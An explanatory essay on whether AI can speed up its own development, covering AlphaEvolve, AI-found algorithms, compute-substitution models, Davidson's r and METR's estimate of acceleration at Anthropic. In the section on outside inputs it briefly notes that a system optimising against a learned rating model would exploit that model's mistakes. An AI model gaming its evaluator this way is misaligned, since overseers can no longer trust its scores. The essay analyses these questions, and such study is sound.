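In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor, a relative of AlphaZero, searched for ways to multiply matrices by playing a game in which each move uses one multiplication and the goal is to complete the calculation in as few moves as possible. For 4-by-4 matrices, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, it found a method that uses 47 multiplications, down from 49 in the best method since 1969. This matters to AI because most of the computation in neural networks is matrix multiplication.

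DeepMind's FunSearch, in 2023, had a language model write short programs, scored them automatically, and gave the best ones back to the model to improve. It found 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, beating the previous record of 496. The method is Levin's search with a better prior, because a program's chance of being tried depends on what the language model has learned about programs and not just on the program's length.

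In 2025, AlphaEvolve applied the same loop to larger programs, including some that Google uses to train its Gemini models. It made one piece of that code 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. Gemini models had proposed the changes, so this is a case of a model speeding up the training of its successors, though only slightly. Judging from these figures, the code took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved about 5 per cent.

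The algorithms of 2026 are more impressive as mathematics but, so far, less useful. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) covers two problems whose textbook methods had barely been improved in decades. Those methods take about n² steps to decide whether any three of n numbers add up to zero (3SUM), and about n³ to find the shortest path between every pair of n points (APSP). Researchers had come to assume that nobody could lower these exponents, and inferred from this that many other problems were hard too. Claude found an algorithm that refutes the assumption. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened the result, bringing the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

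The algorithm calculates selected entries in the product of two thin matrices, one with N rows and D columns and the other with D rows and N columns. Suppose we want N²/√D of the N² entries. Calculating them one at a time takes about N²√D steps, and just writing down the whole product takes N². The new algorithm takes about

N² / D^0.063 steps

It starts from a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which uses a 1981 identity of Arnold Schönhage's. It leaves out operations that contribute only to unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried the same idea with other identities and failed.

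Other researchers had already shown how to turn both 3SUM and shortest paths into a problem of this kind, in order to show that the matrix problem must be hard. When the matrix problem turned out to be easier than they thought, the same conversions gave faster algorithms for both problems. So the main ingredients had been in the archive for years, some of them for four decades, and the scientist in the room could have put them together.

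The gain is tiny because D has to be very small compared with N. The formula above holds when D is at most N^(1/18), so it saves a factor of at most N^0.0035, and converting the original problems loses most of that saving. For a trillion numbers, going from n² to n^1.9992 saves about 2 per cent of the steps. Halving the steps would require about 10^376 numbers. These figures ignore constant factors, and the extra work in such a complicated algorithm almost certainly outweighs a 2 per cent saving.

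The Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, is a similar case. The standard fast method takes about n log n steps. In October OpenAI published a method that takes about n × (log n)^0.9999999999999 steps, though Aaronson, who gives this exponent, says the number of 9s is approximate. On a trillion data points, the new method would save roughly 12 microseconds in a year of computing.

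Step counts also leave out the time a chip spends moving numbers to and from memory, which is often most of the running time. For making a system faster today, AlphaEvolve's 1 per cent gain is more useful than the new exponent for 3SUM. But a small first gain can show that a supposed limit was not real. The exponent for matrix multiplication fell from 3 to 2.81 in 1969 and has kept falling, and Aaronson lists an OpenAI method from October that brings it to 2.25.

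Some of the year's results instead identify searches that a self-improving system can skip. The theorem in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) rules out one class of dramatic quantum speed-ups, for yes-or-no questions about random data. This could save a closed system a long search for speed-ups that don't exist.

### A laboratory made of computers

Machine-learning researchers mostly test their ideas by training a network and measuring how well it does, which requires only computation, whereas biologists need cells. The code, training data and random seed determine the result, much as 2^67 − 1 determines its factors, but usually nobody can find out the result without doing the training. A system confined to a data centre can therefore do real experiments in machine learning. It doesn't have the walking robot's problem of a simulator that differs from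 the world, because the network it trains is the object of study.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published recipe for building models and one public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained models on different combinations and tested them, mainly on multiple-choice questions. Over the period, newer datasets made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Anyone who had the recipes and datasets could have discovered this without more information from outside.

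People improved the datasets partly by collecting more of the web and partly by filtering and extracting text better. A closed system could do only the second. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects, so a closed system could achieve some unknown part of the factor of 12.

The largest of these small experiments used about 10^19 arithmetic operations, less than a day's work for one modern AI chip. A single training run of 10^26 operations uses as much computation as ten million experiments of that size. Small experiments often fail to predict the results of large ones, and much of the dispute about computing power is over how often this happens. If they were reliable, a data centre could use them to test an enormous number of ideas.

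### What still comes from outside

A system in a sealed data centre could keep getting better at predicting the text in its archive, including text it had set aside for testing, but it would receive no new information about the world.

It would also lack new human judgements. A test suite can show that a program works, but not whether people find an explanation clear or an assistant pleasant to deal with. The system could train a model on stored ratings to judge its answers. But if it optimised its answers for that model, it would eventually exploit the model's mistakes, as the robot exploits errors in its simulator.

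The system could design a better chip and test much of the design in simulation, but it could not manufacture the chip.

How much these things matter depends on which part of training brings the gains. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pre-training loss measures how well a model can compress text before any reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, with about the same pre-training loss. They scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. So a model can become much more capable without getting better at predicting text. This helps the case for a closed system, because practice on checkable problems needs only a verifier, although people wrote many of the problems and checks.

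### Would computing power limit self-improvement?

Suppose AI systems do the work of a million extra researchers while the number of chips stays the same. Research might speed up enormously, or the AI systems might spend most of their time waiting for chips.

Economists describe such cases by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. In a simple version, with thinking T and computing power C both equal to 1 today and equally important, the pace of research is

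pace = (½ T^ρ + ½ C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

If σ is below 1 and C stays fixed, even infinite thinking raises the pace to only 2^(−1/ρ) times today's. That multiple is 2 for σ = 0.5, about 5 for σ = 0.7, and about 500 for σ = 0.9. If σ is 1 or more, the pace has no limit.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ in 2025, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they counted each laboratory's total computing power for research, σ was about 2.6, which means no limit on progress from extra thinking. When they instead counted how many experiments each laboratory could run at close to the size of the largest models, σ was about zero, which means extra thinking would add nothing. Both estimates rely on the same four companies during a period when staff and computing power grew together, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Which estimate applies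 depends on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones.

Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, argued in 2025 that computing power would probably not stop a rapid acceleration in its early stages. Better researchers can choose more informative experiments, abandon failures sooner, and find methods that reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Estimates of σ from factories, where one worker can't usefully run ten machines, may be a poor guide to AI research. These are good arguments against a limit of twice today's pace, but they don't establish that there is no limit.

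Even without such a limit, improvements may get harder to find. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes this with a number r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research input

When AI does all the research on fixed hardware, doubling its efficiency doubles the amount of research it can do. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Progress becomes explosive if r is above 1 and keeps slowing if r is below 1. At an r of 1.5, each doubling of total research takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before, while at 0.5 it takes 41 per cent longer. Davidson's 2025 estimates of r ran from about 0.4 to 3.6, with a central estimate of 1.2.

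Such estimates can be too high because they come from years in which training runs kept growing. In one of Davidson's invented examples, a new design is 1.1 times as efficient as the old one in a run of 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10^25. A laboratory that discovered the design at the smaller scale and then scaled up would credit it with the fourfold gain, but a laboratory whose hardware was fixed at the smaller scale would get only the 1.1-fold gain.

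Davidson expects the correction to be small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, before training runs have grown much. In another invented example, a company trains its new model with 3 × 10^25 operations, and last year's methods would have needed 10^26 to match it, a gain in efficiency of about 3.3 times. At last year's scale, the gain is only 2.5 times. Because r compares growth rates, the correction depends on the logarithms of these gains, and the logarithm of 2.5 is about three-quarters of the logarithm of 3.3. A correction of this size would lower an r of 1.2 to about 0.9, which would mean that progress slows instead of accelerating. The example is no evidence about the real value of r, but it shows that a small correction could determine whether progress accelerates.

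### Measuring AI's part in AI research

METR's RE-Bench, released in 2024, was an early comparison of AI agents with human experts on seven machine-learning research tasks. The best agents scored about four times as high as the humans when each had two hours per task, but the humans scored about twice as high as the agents when each had 32 hours. The agents could already try ideas quickly, but they gained less from extra time than the humans did.

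By 2026 METR could look for effects on a whole company. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data and staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that, since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on an index of many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

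METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from continuing in the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that outsiders cannot judge the finding about bottlenecks because Anthropic redacted the analysis. Mowshowitz also notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

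This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development, but it does little to settle the dispute about computing power. If AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration, it raised the pace to about 1.7 times its previous level. In the formula above, about six times as much thinking would produce that increase, even if σ is 0.5 and the limit is 2. Reaching three or four times the old pace without extra chips would be much stronger evidence against a low limit.

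Progress can also speed up for reasons other than self-improvement. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in the field, found that the best scores on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time that reasoning models arrived and the use of reinforcement learning grew. A single good idea, which may well have come from a human, can produce the same curve on a graph as self-improvement.

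Progress in pre-training has sped up even more sharply. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. The logarithm of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The test text came from OpenAI's own code, so the improvement may be smaller for other kinds of text.

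Better methods may explain much of the recent progress. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who thinks that a very large part of the acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently rather than having more of it. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls pre-training loss an excellent research tool, partly because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. A sealed data centre could use the same measure to compare new methods on stored text. Chips may now matter more for finding good methods than for any single large training run. If so, a sealed data centre could improve its models a great deal without growing, but the pace would depend on how many experiments it could run.

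Companies have started to publish more of the information outsiders need to judge this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their research AI does and how they divide their computing power. Davidson wants companies to publish how efficient their new methods are at the previous year's scale. The most direct test would be to give an AI research team a fixed set of chips and no new data for a year, and see whether each improvement came sooner than the one before.
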